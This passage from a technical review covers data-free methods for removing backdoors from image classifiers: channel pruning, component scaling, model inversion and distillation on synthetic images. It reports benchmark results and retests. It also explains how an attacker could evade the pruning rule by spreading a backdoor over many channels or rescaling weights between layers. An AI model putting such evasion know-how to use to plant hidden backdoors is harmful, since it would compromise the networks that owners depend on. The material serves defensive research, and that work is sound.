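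The method can rate two filters as equally sensitive when one is about three times as sensitive as the other. A 3 by 3 filter of ones, applied to a single input channel, has a norm of 3 when laid out as a row of nine numbers. On a large, evenly grey picture, it outputs nine times the picture's brightness at every position away from the edges, so its true sensitivity is close to 9. A filter with a 3 in the centre and zeros elsewhere has the same norm, but its true sensitivity is exactly 3.

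The pruning rule then looks for outliers. For each layer, the defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation s of the channels' norms and prunes every channel whose norm is greater than

μ + u · s

The number u is the only setting. A high u prunes only extreme outliers, and lowering it prunes more channels. Zheng and colleagues apply the rule once to every layer, without fine-tuning afterwards.

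### Why a backdoor shared by many channels escapes the rule

The rule assumes that only a few channels in a layer are unusually sensitive. In a hypothetical layer of 64 channels, 63 have a norm of 1.0 and one has a norm of 2.0. The mean is 1.016 and the standard deviation is 0.124, so with u = 3 the threshold is about 1.39, and the rule prunes the channel with norm 2.0.

Now suppose eight of the 64 channels have a norm of 2.0. The mean rises to 1.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331, so the threshold is about 2.12 and the rule prunes nothing. Raising the eight norms further does not help, because the threshold rises with them. If a share p of the channels have the same raised norm and the rest are equal, the rule prunes the raised channels only when

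p < 1 / (1 + u²)

With u = 3, the rule can prune at most a tenth of a layer. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality shows that this limit holds for any set of norms. The table gives the limits for three values of u used in the experiments below.

| u | Largest share of a layer the rule can prune | Layer of 64 channels | Layer of 512 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 6 channels | 51 channels |
| 5 | 3.8% | 2 channels | 19 channels |
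| 9 | 1.2% | none | 6 channels |

The limit protects accuracy because applying the rule once cannot strip a layer of its channels. But it can also let a backdoor survive if the backdoor is spread over many channels, no matter how sensitive those channels are.

An attacker who knows the rule has an even easier way around it. In these networks, halving a channel's output and doubling the next layer's weights on that channel leaves the network's output unchanged. The channel's norm falls by half, so the rule may no longer prune it. The doubled weights raise norms in the next layer, but the increase can be spread across many channels, and an increase shared that widely does not trigger pruning. The attacker can make this change after training, without any images. The norms that CLP compares therefore depend partly on how a network's weights are scaled between layers, so CLP can prune different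 channels from two networks that behave identically.

### Trigger-activated change

Zheng and colleagues needed to check that channels with high norms really are the ones that respond to a trigger. For this they defined trigger-activated change, which measures how much a trigger alters a channel's output. For channel k it is

average over test images x of ‖ Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(T(x)) ‖

where Fₖ(x) is the channel's output for image x and T adds the trigger. A channel that ignores the trigger scores close to zero.

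The channel Lipschitz pruning paper plots each channel's trigger-activated change against its sensitivity bound, layer by layer, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor. It reports a strong correlation. In some layers, a few channels had an extremely high trigger-activated change, and most of these also had an abnormally high bound. This supports the method's central assumption, but the plots cover only one network with one patch trigger.

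An owner cannot calculate trigger-activated change without the trigger, so CLP uses the norm instead. BackdoorBench's documentation therefore describes the pruning step as relying on an estimate of trigger-activated change. The measure remains in use, and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) bases a repair on reconstructing these changes.

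### The original results

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on ResNet-18 networks against seven attacks on each of two datasets, with u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the mean attack success rate fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, and mean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. CLP did worst against the Input-aware attack, which still sent 9.88% of triggered images to the target class. One of the seven attacks had no single target class and instead moved triggered images to the next class in the list. CLP reduced its success rate from 93.89% to 1.06%, which might be expected because the method doesn't involve searching for a target class.

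On Tiny ImageNet, CLP reduced the mean attack success rate from 97.47% to 1.89% and lowered accuracy by 1.04 points. The largest accuracy loss was 3.02 points, for SSBA. On both datasets, CLP left a lower mean attack success rate than fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and ANP, although those four methods used clean images.

CLP is also fast because it passes no images through the network. It took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while the other repair methods took 12 to 26 seconds on a GPU.

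The share of poisoned images used in some of these tests is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues state a default of 10% of the training set, but in their comparison of 1%, 5% and 10%, most figures in the 1% row are identical to the main CIFAR-10 results. The labels for the 1% and 10% rows are probably swapped, in which case the main results do use 10%. The text says that the clean-label backdoor was hardest to remove at 1%, with about 10% attack success left, but that figure appears in the 10% row. The networks in that row also have higher clean accuracy before the repair, as one would expect if they had seen fewer poisoned images. CLP left an attack success rate of about 10% or less in all three rows, so a labeling error would make little difference to the overall result.

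### Choosing u without images

Zheng and colleagues also varied u and plotted accuracy and attack success rate. As u decreased, the attack success rate usually fell sharply well before accuracy began to drop, leaving a range of safe settings. For Blended, any value from 3 to 5 worked well. The range was narrowest for the clean-label attack, and they suggest this is because the sensitive channels in that network had less extreme norms. Near u = 0, the rule removes so many channels that the network's predictions become meaningless, and in some cases the network assigned every triggered image to the target class.

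The best setting also depended on the network's design. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, a value of about 9 worked best for VGG-16, an older design that stacks its layers in a simple sequence, but it did not work on the other designs. Zheng and colleagues recommend a value between 3 and 4 for general use.

At the setting of 9 used for VGG-16, CLP cannot prune any channels in a layer of 64 and can prune at most six in a layer of 512. The backdoor in that network must therefore have depended on a few extreme channels in the wider layers, which is the case that suits CLP best.

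An owner without data cannot draw these curves and must choose u using only the list of norms and the number of channels that each value of u would remove.

### Two retests with opposite results

Lin and colleagues compared CLP with other repairs on the 16 combinations of attack and dataset described earlier, using BackdoorBench's default settings. CLP succeeded in only two of them, the Input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 and the Trojan attack on Tiny ImageNet. The mean attack success rate after CLP was 75.02% on CIFAR-10, 80.82% on Tiny ImageNet and 90.69% on CIFAR-100. Under the same rule, each of the five repairs that used clean images succeeded in at least five combinations.

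A different retest largely reproduced the original result. *Clean and Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used CLP as a baseline for its own data-free method. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training images poisoned, CLP reduced the mean attack success rate across six attacks from 99.42% to 2.35%. But mean accuracy fell from 93.74% to 89.33%, more than six times the loss Zheng and colleagues had reported.

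The table compares the three sets of results on CIFAR-10 for the five attacks they share. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate after pruning, except in the last row.

| Attack | Zheng and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Phan and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Lin and colleagues, PreAct-ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.46% / 1.38% | 88.45% / 3.29% | 90.06% / 77.50% |
| Blended | 94.07% / 1.90% | 87.79% / 4.42% | 91.32% / 99.74% |
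| Trojan | 93.54% / 2.06% | 90.34% / 1.42% | 92.98% / 100.00% |
| Input-aware | 92.78% / 9.88% | 90.55% / 1.27% | 90.30% / 2.17% |
| WaNet | 94.06% / 0.56% | 89.68% / 1.64% | 81.91% / 78.42% |
| Mean | 93.58% / 3.16% | 89.36% / 2.41% | 89.31% / 71.57% |
| Mean before pruning | 94.09% / 99.44% | 93.84% / 99.31% | 92.03% / 96.59% |

In Phan and colleagues' tests on other datasets, CLP sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. On CIFAR-100, it left a mean attack success rate of 2.29%, but accuracy fell from 70.05% to 51.37%. For one BadNets network, accuracy fell from 74.35% to 44.78%. On traffic signs, CLP reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point on average and left an attack success rate of 8.08%.

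Phan and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their CLP results contain at least one apparent error. In their comparison of network designs on CIFAR-10, CLP has exactly the same accuracy and attack success rate on two different designs, once for BadNets and once for Input-aware. This casts some doubt on those figures but not on the main comparison, where the individual results match the averages.

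### Why the retest by Lin and colleagues failed

The clearest difference is the network design. Both ResNet-18 and PreAct-ResNet18 consist of blocks of layers with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. ResNet-18 applies batch normalisation directly after each convolution, while PreAct-ResNet18 applies it before, so the output of a block's last convolution passes through the addition before it is normalised. CLP combines each convolution with the normalisation that directly follows it, but some convolutions in PreAct-ResNet18 have no normalisation directly after them.

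In *Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, rkteddy, who maintains the method's published code, tells users to adapt the code when testing it on other architectures, such as pre-activation ResNets and VGG. If the benchmark's version did not handle PreAct-ResNet18 correctly, it would have computed the wrong norms for some channels. This explanation is an inference that neither paper tests.

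In an additional experiment, however, Lin and colleagues ran CLP on an ordinary ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate fell from 94.80% to 9.02%, and accuracy fell by only 0.23 points. On PreAct-ResNet18, CLP had reduced the same attack's success rate only from 95.03% to 77.50%. Both results came from the same researchers and dataset, so the design of the network, or the way the code handles it, probably accounts for much of the failure. The comparison covers only one attack and one network of each design.

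Network design cannot be the whole explanation. CLP removed the Input-aware backdoor from PreAct-ResNet18, so it can work on that design. In the same additional experiment, its results also differed between two VGG-19 networks with different backdoors. CLP reduced the attack success rate of the LF backdoor from 93.83% to 14.61%, but left the Trojan backdoor almost untouched, with a success rate of 99.70%.

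On Tiny ImageNet, CLP lowered mean accuracy by only 0.12 points but left four of the five backdoors almost fully active. The same happened with the Trojan attack on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 0.44 points and the attack still worked every time. The rule may have pruned very few channels in these networks, either because u was too high or because the backdoor was spread over too many channels. A lower u might have helped.

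Pruning failed in a different way against WaNet. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by more than 9 points and still left an attack success rate of 78.42%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 64.04% to 25.90%, while the backdoor still worked on 83.49% of triggered images. The networks needed the channels with the highest norms to classify ordinary images, and pruning those channels did not disable the backdoor. Lowering u would have damaged these networks further. The ranking of channels was wrong, whether because of the network, the code or the norm as a measure.

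Training may also matter, because it determines the size of the weights. Zheng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 150 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.1, while Phan and colleagues used a rate of 0.01. CLP removed the backdoors in both cases, so a lower rate alone does not make CLP fail on ResNet-18. The lower rate could still explain some of the difference in accuracy. No one has varied the training settings while keeping the design, the attack and u fixed.

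For an owner, the disagreement matters more than its cause, because a downloaded network may have any design and any training history.

### *Clean and Compact*: weakening components instead of removing channels

Like CLP, *Clean and Compact* by Phan and colleagues is based on the idea that a trigger exploits unusually sensitive parts of a network. It splits each layer's weights into components, each a pattern that can span many channels, instead of examining whole channels as CLP does.

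The standard way to split a matrix like this is the singular value decomposition. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The largest singular value equals the spectral norm, so the strongest pattern is the one that gives the layer its greatest sensitivity. A convolutional layer has weights for every pair of output and input channels, so Phan and colleagues use a related method, Tucker-2 decomposition:

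W = G ×₁ U₁ ×₂ U₂

U₁ contains combinations of output channels, U₂ contains combinations of input channels, and G is a block of numbers that measures how strongly each pair of combinations is connected.

To find outliers, the method scores each of a layer's singular values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It scales down components whose score exceeds a threshold, which Phan and colleagues set at 4, and leaves the rest unchanged. This resembles CLP's rule, but it weakens outliers instead of removing them. It could in principle also catch a backdoor spread over many channels, as long as those channels together form one strong pattern.

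In a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor, Phan and colleagues found that triggered pictures produced much stronger activity in the last convolutional layer than clean ones. As they lowered the threshold, activity for triggered pictures fell towards the normal level, while activity for clean pictures hardly changed.

Scaling alone reduces accuracy, so a second stage fine-tunes the network on 5,120 synthetic images generated from the network itself. The original backdoored network serves as the teacher because it is the most accurate on ordinary images. Copying it would restore the backdoor, so the method also creates slightly altered versions of the synthetic images, designed to be misclassified. Many of these are classified as the target class, which suggests that they exploit the backdoor. Fine-tuning trains the scaled network to match the teacher's predictions on the unaltered images and to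 differ from them on the altered ones. Only the batch normalisation layers change during this stage, which lasts five passes over the images.

On CIFAR-10, *Clean and Compact* reduced the mean attack success rate across six attacks from 99.42% to 2.18% and mean accuracy from 93.74% to 91.82%. CLP removed the backdoors about as well but left accuracy 2.49 points lower. The accuracy gap was much larger on CIFAR-100, where *Clean and Compact* kept 67.06% accuracy and CLP kept 51.37%. *Clean and Compact* left an attack success rate of 3.55% on that dataset.

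Phan and colleagues also ran the stages separately on four of the attacks. The table gives their mean results, with CLP's results for the same attacks.

| Repair | Mean accuracy | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.91% | 99.14% |
| Scaling only | 90.28% | 7.42% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic images only | 93.76% | 90.12% |
| Both stages | 91.88% | 2.47% |
| CLP | 89.12% | 2.66% |

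Scaling removes most of the backdoor's effect, but on its own it left a higher attack success rate than CLP. More than half of the accuracy advantage over CLP comes from fine-tuning on synthetic images. The same fine-tuning lowered CLP's mean accuracy from 89.12% to about 76%. Phan and colleagues suggest this may be because CLP prunes the batch normalisation layers that the fine-tuning relies on.

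*Clean and Compact* overstates its advantage over repairs that use clean images. Phan and colleagues report an accuracy gain of at least 2 points over three methods that had 1% of the clean training data. But one of these, NAD, had a mean accuracy of 91.43%, only 0.39 points lower than theirs, and was more accurate against WaNet. Matching NAD without any real images would still be impressive. However, the tests covered ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, where CLP also removed most of the backdoor, but not PreAct-ResNet18, where CLP often failed.

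In *Clean and Compact*, Phan and colleagues also tested their defense against an attacker who knows how it works. This attacker applied the scaling step after each pass through the training data, so that the backdoor would have to survive it. The defense still reduced the attack success rate to between 1.64% and 3.79% for four attacks. They did not test an attacker who rearranges the weights after training without changing the network's predictions.

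Discarding the weakest components of the decomposition can also make the network smaller. At a quarter of its original size, a repaired ResNet-18 ran 1.83 times as fast and had a mean accuracy of about 91% across eight attacks, compared with about 94% before the repair. When Phan and colleagues used CLP to halve the network instead, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing. CLP was not designed for compression, and its usual rule would remove far less than half the network.

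## Reconstructing substitute training images from the model

*Clean and Compact* recovers accuracy by fine-tuning on images that it generates from the network. Such images could also support a complete repair if they resemble the missing training data closely enough, because the defender could then use them in any method that normally needs clean images. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) did this three years before CLP appeared. However, the generated images may contain the trigger, and they may expose the private data that the owner was not allowed to see.

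### Model inversion

Training adjusts a network's weights to fit a fixed set of images. Model inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image instead. The defender chooses a class t, starts from random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction makes the network more confident that the image belongs to t. DeepInspect minimises

1 − f(x, t) + AuxInfo(x)

where f(x, t) is the network's confidence in class t for image x. AuxInfo is an optional penalty on images that conflict with what the defender knows about the real ones. The method comes from a privacy attack that Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart published in 2015.

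Many pixel patterns get high-confidence predictions from a network, but few of them look like pictures. Reconstruction that optimises only for confidence therefore usually produces something close to noise, especially for colour images and deep networks.

### How DeepInspect finds and removes a backdoor

DeepInspect first reconstructs images for every class. It then trains a generator, a second network that turns random numbers z and a class t into a candidate trigger G(z, t). The defender adds this trigger to the reconstructed images, and the generator learns to minimise

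L_trigger + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · L_pert

L_trigger falls as the inspected network assigns more of the altered images to class t. L_GAN is meant to keep the altered images hard to distinguish from unaltered ones. L_pert keeps the trigger small by penalizing pixel changes only when their total exceeds a set limit. The defender chooses the weights γ₁ and γ₂ so that the generated triggers work at least 95% of the time.

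Like Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect then looks for a class with an abnormally small trigger. It measures how far each class's trigger size lies below the median, divides that distance by a robust estimate of the standard deviation, and flags any class that scores above 2. In tests on five backdoored networks and their clean counterparts, this rule produced no errors. That is surprising for the largest networks, because if trigger sizes followed the normal distribution the rule is based on, about 60 of the 2,622 classes in a clean face recognition network would score above 2 by chance.

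The repair is the same as in Neural Cleanse, except that it uses reconstructed images instead of clean ones. The defender adds generated triggers for the flagged class to 15% of these images and fine-tunes the network for ten passes. Chen, Fu and colleagues tested the repair on BadNets backdoors in digit and traffic sign classifiers, and on Trojan backdoors in larger networks.

| Network | Classes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
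|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 98.8% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 7.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 96.1% | 97.1% | 98.9% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 98.3% | 9.4% |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 70.8% | 70.1% | 99.9% | 9.7% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 71.4% | 70.9% | 97.4% | 8.9% |

For ResNet-18, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. The repair hardly changed accuracy in any network, but it only weakened the backdoors. A clean network with 2,622 classes would almost never mistake a face for the target person, so an attack success rate of 9.7% means the trigger still worked on about one face in ten. With clean images, the same repair reduced attack success to about 3%.

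Reconstructed images also seem to make detection harder. When Chen, Fu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on them, it missed traffic sign triggers of 2 by 2, 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels. With clean images, Neural Cleanse flagged the target class for triggers up to 14 by 14. DeepInspect detected all of these triggers but missed a backdoor with seven target classes in a digit classifier.

Chen, Fu and colleagues describe DeepInspect as a black-box method, meaning that the defender needs only the image size, the number of classes and the network's confidence scores, not access to its internals. This description can apply only to detection, because the repair changes the weights. An owner with the full network can do both. A more serious restriction is that the generator does not take the image being altered as input, so it can produce a patch or a fixed overlay but not a WaNet warp or an Input-aware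 trigger, which depend on the image. All five test networks had fixed triggers.

### Claims to be the first data-free repair

Yan and colleagues describe their 2023 method, DHBE, as the first to their knowledge that erases backdoors without extra training data. However, DeepInspect reported such a repair in 2019, and CLP followed in 2022. Yan and colleagues cite DeepInspect but group it with defences that assume a clean or synthetic dataset. The distinction is small, since DeepInspect generates its synthetic dataset from the network and DHBE also trains on synthetic images. Zheng and colleagues present CLP as data-free and do not mention DeepInspect in their review of earlier defences, although CLP, unlike DeepInspect, uses no images at all.

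*Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepInspect as the only earlier work to combine model inversion with backdoor removal, but also claims to be the first investigation of the connection between the two. DeepInspect is the earliest of these four methods, so the later claims to be first hold only in a narrower sense.

### DeepInversion and the statistics stored in a network

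Batch normalisation layers store more information about the training images than the class scores reveal. For every channel, each such layer stores a mean and a variance, the square of the standard deviation, which it estimated during training. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used these numbers in a method called DeepInversion. It adjusts a batch of images x̂ with chosen labels y to minimise

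error( f(x̂), y ) + α₁ · R_TV(x̂) + α₂ · ‖x̂‖ + α₃ · R_feature(x̂)

The first term makes the network assign each image to its chosen class. R_TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle, and the third term penalises extreme pixel values. The last term is new:

R_feature(x̂) = Σ ‖ μₗ(x̂) − mₗ ‖ + Σ ‖ σ²ₗ(x̂) − s²ₗ ‖

Both sums run over the layers l. Here μₗ(x̂) and σ²ₗ(x̂) are the means and variances of the channels when the batch passes through the network, and mₗ and s²ₗ are the stored values from training. A noise image may produce the desired output at the final layer, but it will produce unusual activity in earlier layers, and this term penalises the difference from the stored values.

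Yin and colleagues tested the images by training a new network on them. The original network, a ResNet-34 with 95.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, was the teacher. A student trained on images optimised only for class confidence reached 13.61%, little better than guessing. Adding the two pixel penalties raised this to 29.98%, and adding the stored statistics raised it to 91.43%. On ImageNet, a student trained on 140,000 synthetic images reached 73.8%, compared with 77.26% for its teacher.

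A different network, VGG-11, correctly classified 80.1% of the images reconstructed from an ImageNet ResNet-50, but only 6.7% of those made without the stored statistics. The images therefore show features of the classes, not just quirks of one network.

*Dreaming to Distill* reports that generating 215,000 ImageNet-sized images took 2,800 GPU hours, although a version that starts at low resolution was about ten times as fast. Repairs need far fewer images, and at the faster rate, 20 for each of 1,000 classes would take about a day on one GPU. Judging image quality is a harder problem for an owner. The survey *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* (2021) points out that nobody can do this until a network has learned from the images. Even then, an owner needs test images to judge their quality.

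### How well reconstructed images replace clean ones

Chen, Zeng and colleagues compared several sources of images for repairing backdoored traffic sign classifiers. They used i-BAU, the trigger-searching method that Lin and colleagues also tested, for every repair. One source was DeepInspect's form of inversion. Another, GMI, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. GMI searches only images that the generator can make, so the results look like traffic signs.

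GMI needs real photographs to train its generator. Chen, Zeng and colleagues used Chinese signs for a classifier of German signs and a public collection of celebrity faces for face recognition. GMI is data-free as defined here only if such pictures count as unrelated to the task. The owner of a medical network may have trouble finding comparable pictures.

Their own method, FRED, adds two requirements to GMI. First, a small change to a reconstructed image should not alter the network's output, because otherwise i-BAU finds these small changes instead of the real trigger. Second, a small change to the weights should not alter the network's error on the image. Clean training images already have this property, and images without it move the weights away from their accurate values. The table gives the means over eight attacks, with 20 images per class for every repair except CLP.

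| Images used in the repair | Mean accuracy | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Clean images | 96.6% | 4.5% |
| DeepInspect's inversion | 62.8% | 25.9% |
| GMI | 88.1% | 21.9% |
| FRED | 93.0% | 7.1% |
| None (CLP) | 67.8% | 29.3% |

DeepInspect's form of inversion did much worse here than in the original paper. Against a Trojan square trigger, accuracy fell from 98% to 45%, and against WaNet it fell to 17% while the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. i-BAU replaced DeepInspect's trigger generator and fine-tuning, so this is not a retest of the whole method. The results suggest that noise-like images are a poor basis for a repair that changes the weights substantially.

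In its developers' own tests, FRED worked nearly as well as clean images, but it still left an attack success rate of 22% against the Blended attack. Its results also depend on which photographs are used to train the generator. On a CIFAR-10 network with an Input-aware backdoor, FRED left an attack success rate of 2% with a generator trained on Tiny ImageNet and 24% with one trained on Caltech-256, a smaller collection.

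CLP's low average comes mainly from four networks. On two of them it reduced accuracy to 18% and 1%, although Phan and colleagues had found that it lowered accuracy on traffic signs by less than a percentage point. Chen, Zeng and colleagues argue that CLP fails when the trigger changes the image a lot, as WaNet and Blended do. But CLP removed both backdoors from CIFAR-10 networks in its original tests, so the amount of change cannot be the whole explanation.

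### Why a reconstructed image may contain the trigger

Model inversion searches for any image features that raise the network's confidence in a class. In a backdoored network, the trigger raises confidence in the target class by changing very few pixels. A 3 by 3 patch changes less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture, whereas drawing a recognisable truck requires coordinated changes across the whole image. The penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels does little to keep the trigger out of the reconstructed images, because a small patch has short edges.

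Matching the stored statistics may even favour images that contain the trigger. Suppose a channel outputs 0 for clean images and 10 for images with the trigger, and a tenth of the training images had the trigger. The stored mean is then 1 and the stored variance is 9. DeepInversion penalises a batch without triggers, because its mean and variance are both 0, while a batch in which one image in ten has the trigger matches both stored values exactly. If a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is poisoned, about half of the images labelled as the target class contain the trigger, so an accurate reconstruction of that class would contain it too.

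Chen, Zeng and colleagues explain that if reconstructed images of the target class contain the trigger, fine-tuning on them strengthens the link between trigger and class that the defender wants to break. They point out that DeepInspect's developers overlooked this. DeepInspect still reduced attack success below 10%, so any triggers in its images did not prevent the repair from working. They may partly explain why clean images did better, reducing attack success to 3%, but no experiment isolates their effect.

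FRED seems to avoid the problem because its generator learned from clean photographs. Chen, Zeng and colleagues reconstructed 100 images per class from traffic sign networks with four kinds of backdoor, and trained a separate classifier to recognise the triggers. The classifier found no triggers in the images, even after the researchers tried to push them towards their triggered versions. When half of the generator's training images contained a trigger, the detection rate was still only 2%.

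They also offer a proof that a properly trained generator cannot produce triggered images, but it provides little assurance in practice because it assumes that the generator and its opponent have almost exactly reached a balance in which neither can improve. For a generator with 100 random inputs and plausible values for the other quantities, the permitted deviation from that balance is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far smaller than real training could achieve. The experiment is better evidence, but it covers only images from a pre-trained generator. DeepInspect and DeepInversion adjust pixels directly, so their images may contain triggers. Yan and colleagues found that a student model trained on inverted images often acquired the backdoor too.

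### The privacy risk of reconstructed images

DeepInspect cites privacy as the reason users do not receive the training data, then reconstructs training images from networks that recognise 2,622 people. It does not discuss whether the reconstructed images could compromise anyone's privacy.

The privacy risk depends on what the classes are. An image of a typical brown bear reveals nothing about any particular training photograph. In a face recognition network, each class is a person, so even an image that shows only the typical features of a class is a likeness of that person. In a medical network, the classes may be diagnoses, and the main danger is that the network has memorised an individual patient's scan.

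Yin and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing synthetic images with the most similar real ones. The images differed, which the researchers take as evidence that DeepInversion captures the general appearance of a class rather than copying individual pictures. They show the comparison for one ImageNet class, hand-held computers. A model owner without the training images cannot repeat the check.

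Repairing a network with reconstructed images turns information hidden in its weights into pictures that people can store, view and share. That information was already exposed, because anyone who has the network can invert it. But a hospital that refused to release its scans might well object to a software firm keeping reconstructions of them.

Yan and colleagues raise this objection to inversion and argue that DHBE avoids it. Their generator learns to make images on which two networks disagree, and they say that its output shows no features of the training data. They support this with a figure comparing generated samples with training images. The two sets look different, but a few samples are not enough to measure privacy. A proper test could search the training set for the closest match to each synthetic image, or check whether an independent face recognition system identifies the person.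 Even if the images reveal nothing, the repaired network has learned to reproduce the original's behaviour on ordinary pictures, so an attacker may still be able to invert it.

More realistic reconstructions can improve a repair while exposing more of the private data, but a repair needs more than realism. Chen, Zeng and colleagues also tried a stronger generator whose traffic signs looked almost perfect, and the average attack success rate after repair was still more than ten times the rate with clean images. Their results improved when they made the images more stable under small changes, so it may be possible to make useful substitute images that do not resemble anyone's data.

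## Distillation on synthetic images can copy the backdoor

An owner can distil a backdoored network into a new student network instead of repairing it. The student starts with random weights, so it has no backdoor at first, and if the owner has clean images, the trigger never appears in its training. An owner without data has to use substitute images, and the student then often learns the backdoor too. Yan and colleagues found this with inverted images, and Hong and colleagues tested it more widely in 2023, with ten backdoors and three sources of substitute images.

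### Distillation without training data

For each image x, the teacher T and the student S both output a list of probabilities, one for each class. Training adjusts the student to minimise

D( T(x) ‖ S(x) ) = Σ tᵢ · log( tᵢ / sᵢ )

where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class i. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two lists are identical. It is large when the student gives a low probability to a class that the teacher considers likely. The images need no labels, because the teacher's probabilities take their place.

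Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, proposed ZSKT, which produces the images with a generator. Each round of training has two stages. In the first, the generator's weights are updated by one step to increase D, so that the teacher and student disagree more on its images. In the second, the student takes ten steps to reduce D on those images. The teacher never changes. Once the student matches the teacher on one kind of image, making more of them no longer increases D, so the generator shifts to another kind. Yan and colleagues based DHBE on a similar generator and added a penalty on sensitivity to triggers.

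A student can learn from synthetic images that don't look like anything recognizable. Micaelli and Storkey report that their generator's early images resembled coarse textures, and that after about a tenth of the training most were fine patterns with little meaning to a person. On CIFAR-10, a small student trained from a larger teacher with 93.97% accuracy reached 82.44% without any real images. The same small network reached 91.04% when it was trained on the full training set.

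Hong and colleagues tested ZSKT and two other methods. One was CMI, from *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021). Like ZSKT, CMI looks for images on which the two networks disagree, but it adds requirements that make the images more varied and improve their quality.

The other method uses one large picture instead of a generator. Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, cut many patches out of the picture, rotated, distorted and recoloured them, and trained a student on the teacher's outputs for them. Their best CIFAR-10 student reached 94.14% accuracy, compared with 95.26% for a student distilled on all 50,000 real images. The picture has to be rich in detail. In a test with a smaller student, a picture of animals gave 93.28% and a city scene 93.13%, but random noise gave 69.30%.

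### Why the generator can find the trigger

Suppose the student already classifies ordinary pictures much as the teacher does, but has no backdoor. Take a picture x₀ that does not belong to the target class and add the trigger δ. The student ignores the trigger, so S(x₀ + δ) = S(x₀), while the teacher switches to the target class. Hong and colleagues conclude that

D( T(x₀ + δ) ‖ S(x₀ + δ) ) = D( T(x₀ + δ) ‖ S(x₀) ) ≥ D( T(x₀) ‖ S(x₀) )

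The difference can be large. In an invented example, the classes are cat, dog and frog, and the attacker's target is frog. On a clean picture of a cat, the teacher outputs 90%, 5% and 5%, and the student outputs 80%, 10% and 10%, so D is about 0.037. When the trigger is added, the teacher outputs 1%, 1% and 98% while the student's output stays the same, and D rises to 2.17, nearly 60 times as much.

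Training rewards the generator for disagreement, and few changes to an image increase that reward as much as adding the trigger. Once the generator's images contain the trigger, or something with the same effect, the second stage of each round trains the student to predict the target class for them. The disagreement then disappears and the generator shifts to other images, but the student keeps the backdoor.

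The inequality holds only once the student's outputs roughly match the teacher's on ordinary pictures. An untrained student's outputs differ from the teacher's on almost every picture, so at the start the generator gains no special advantage from the trigger. The argument also doesn't prove that the generator will find the trigger. The generator's weights change in small steps, and if half a trigger has no effect on the teacher, the training signal doesn't direct those steps towards the whole one. Hong and colleagues claim only that the generator may find it, so experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

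### Ten backdoors and four ways to distil

Hong and colleagues trained ten teachers on CIFAR-10, each with a different backdoor in 10% of its training images. They distilled each teacher in four ways: with 10,000 clean images, with ZSKT, with CMI and with patches of a single unrelated picture. Distillation on clean images did not pass on the backdoors. Each of the data-free methods passed on three to eight of the ten backdoors with an attack success rate above 90%.

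The table gives their detailed results for ZSKT, where the student was about a third of the teacher's size. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate. The last column adds their defence, ABD, which the sections below explain.

| Trigger | Teacher | Student, clean images | Student, ZSKT | Student, ZSKT with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 92.1% / 99.9% | 74.6% / 4.3% | 71.9% / 96.9% | 68.3% / 0.7% |
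| Trojan, 3 by 3 square | 93.4% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 1.7% | 80.9% / 96.8% | 71.7% / 33.3% |
| Trojan, watermark | 93.8% / 100% | 77.5% / 11.1% | 82.7% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 22.5% |
| Blended | 93.9% / 99.7% | 78.0% / 4.3% | 77.0% / 74.4% | 71.5% / 23.1% |
| Trojan, 8 by 8 square | 93.7% / 99.6% | 72.6% / 17.8% | 80.5% / 57.2% | 75.2% / 9.3% |
| BadNets, square | 93.4% / 97.8% | 76.2% / 9.1% | 80.8% / 37.8% | 77.9% / 1.9% |
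| Clean-label | 91.2% / 94.3% | 69.4% / 2.1% | 76.8% / 17.5% | 67.4% / 10.2% |
| Invisible, first type | 92.4% / 99.6% | 79.2% / 3.7% | 72.8% / 8.3% | 69.4% / 0% |
| Invisible, second type | 93.9% / 100% | 77.2% / 1.2% | 82.0% / 0.3% | 70.7% / 1.9% |
| SIG | 90.5% / 97.3% | 77.4% / 0% | 77.9% / 0% | 72.2% / 0% |
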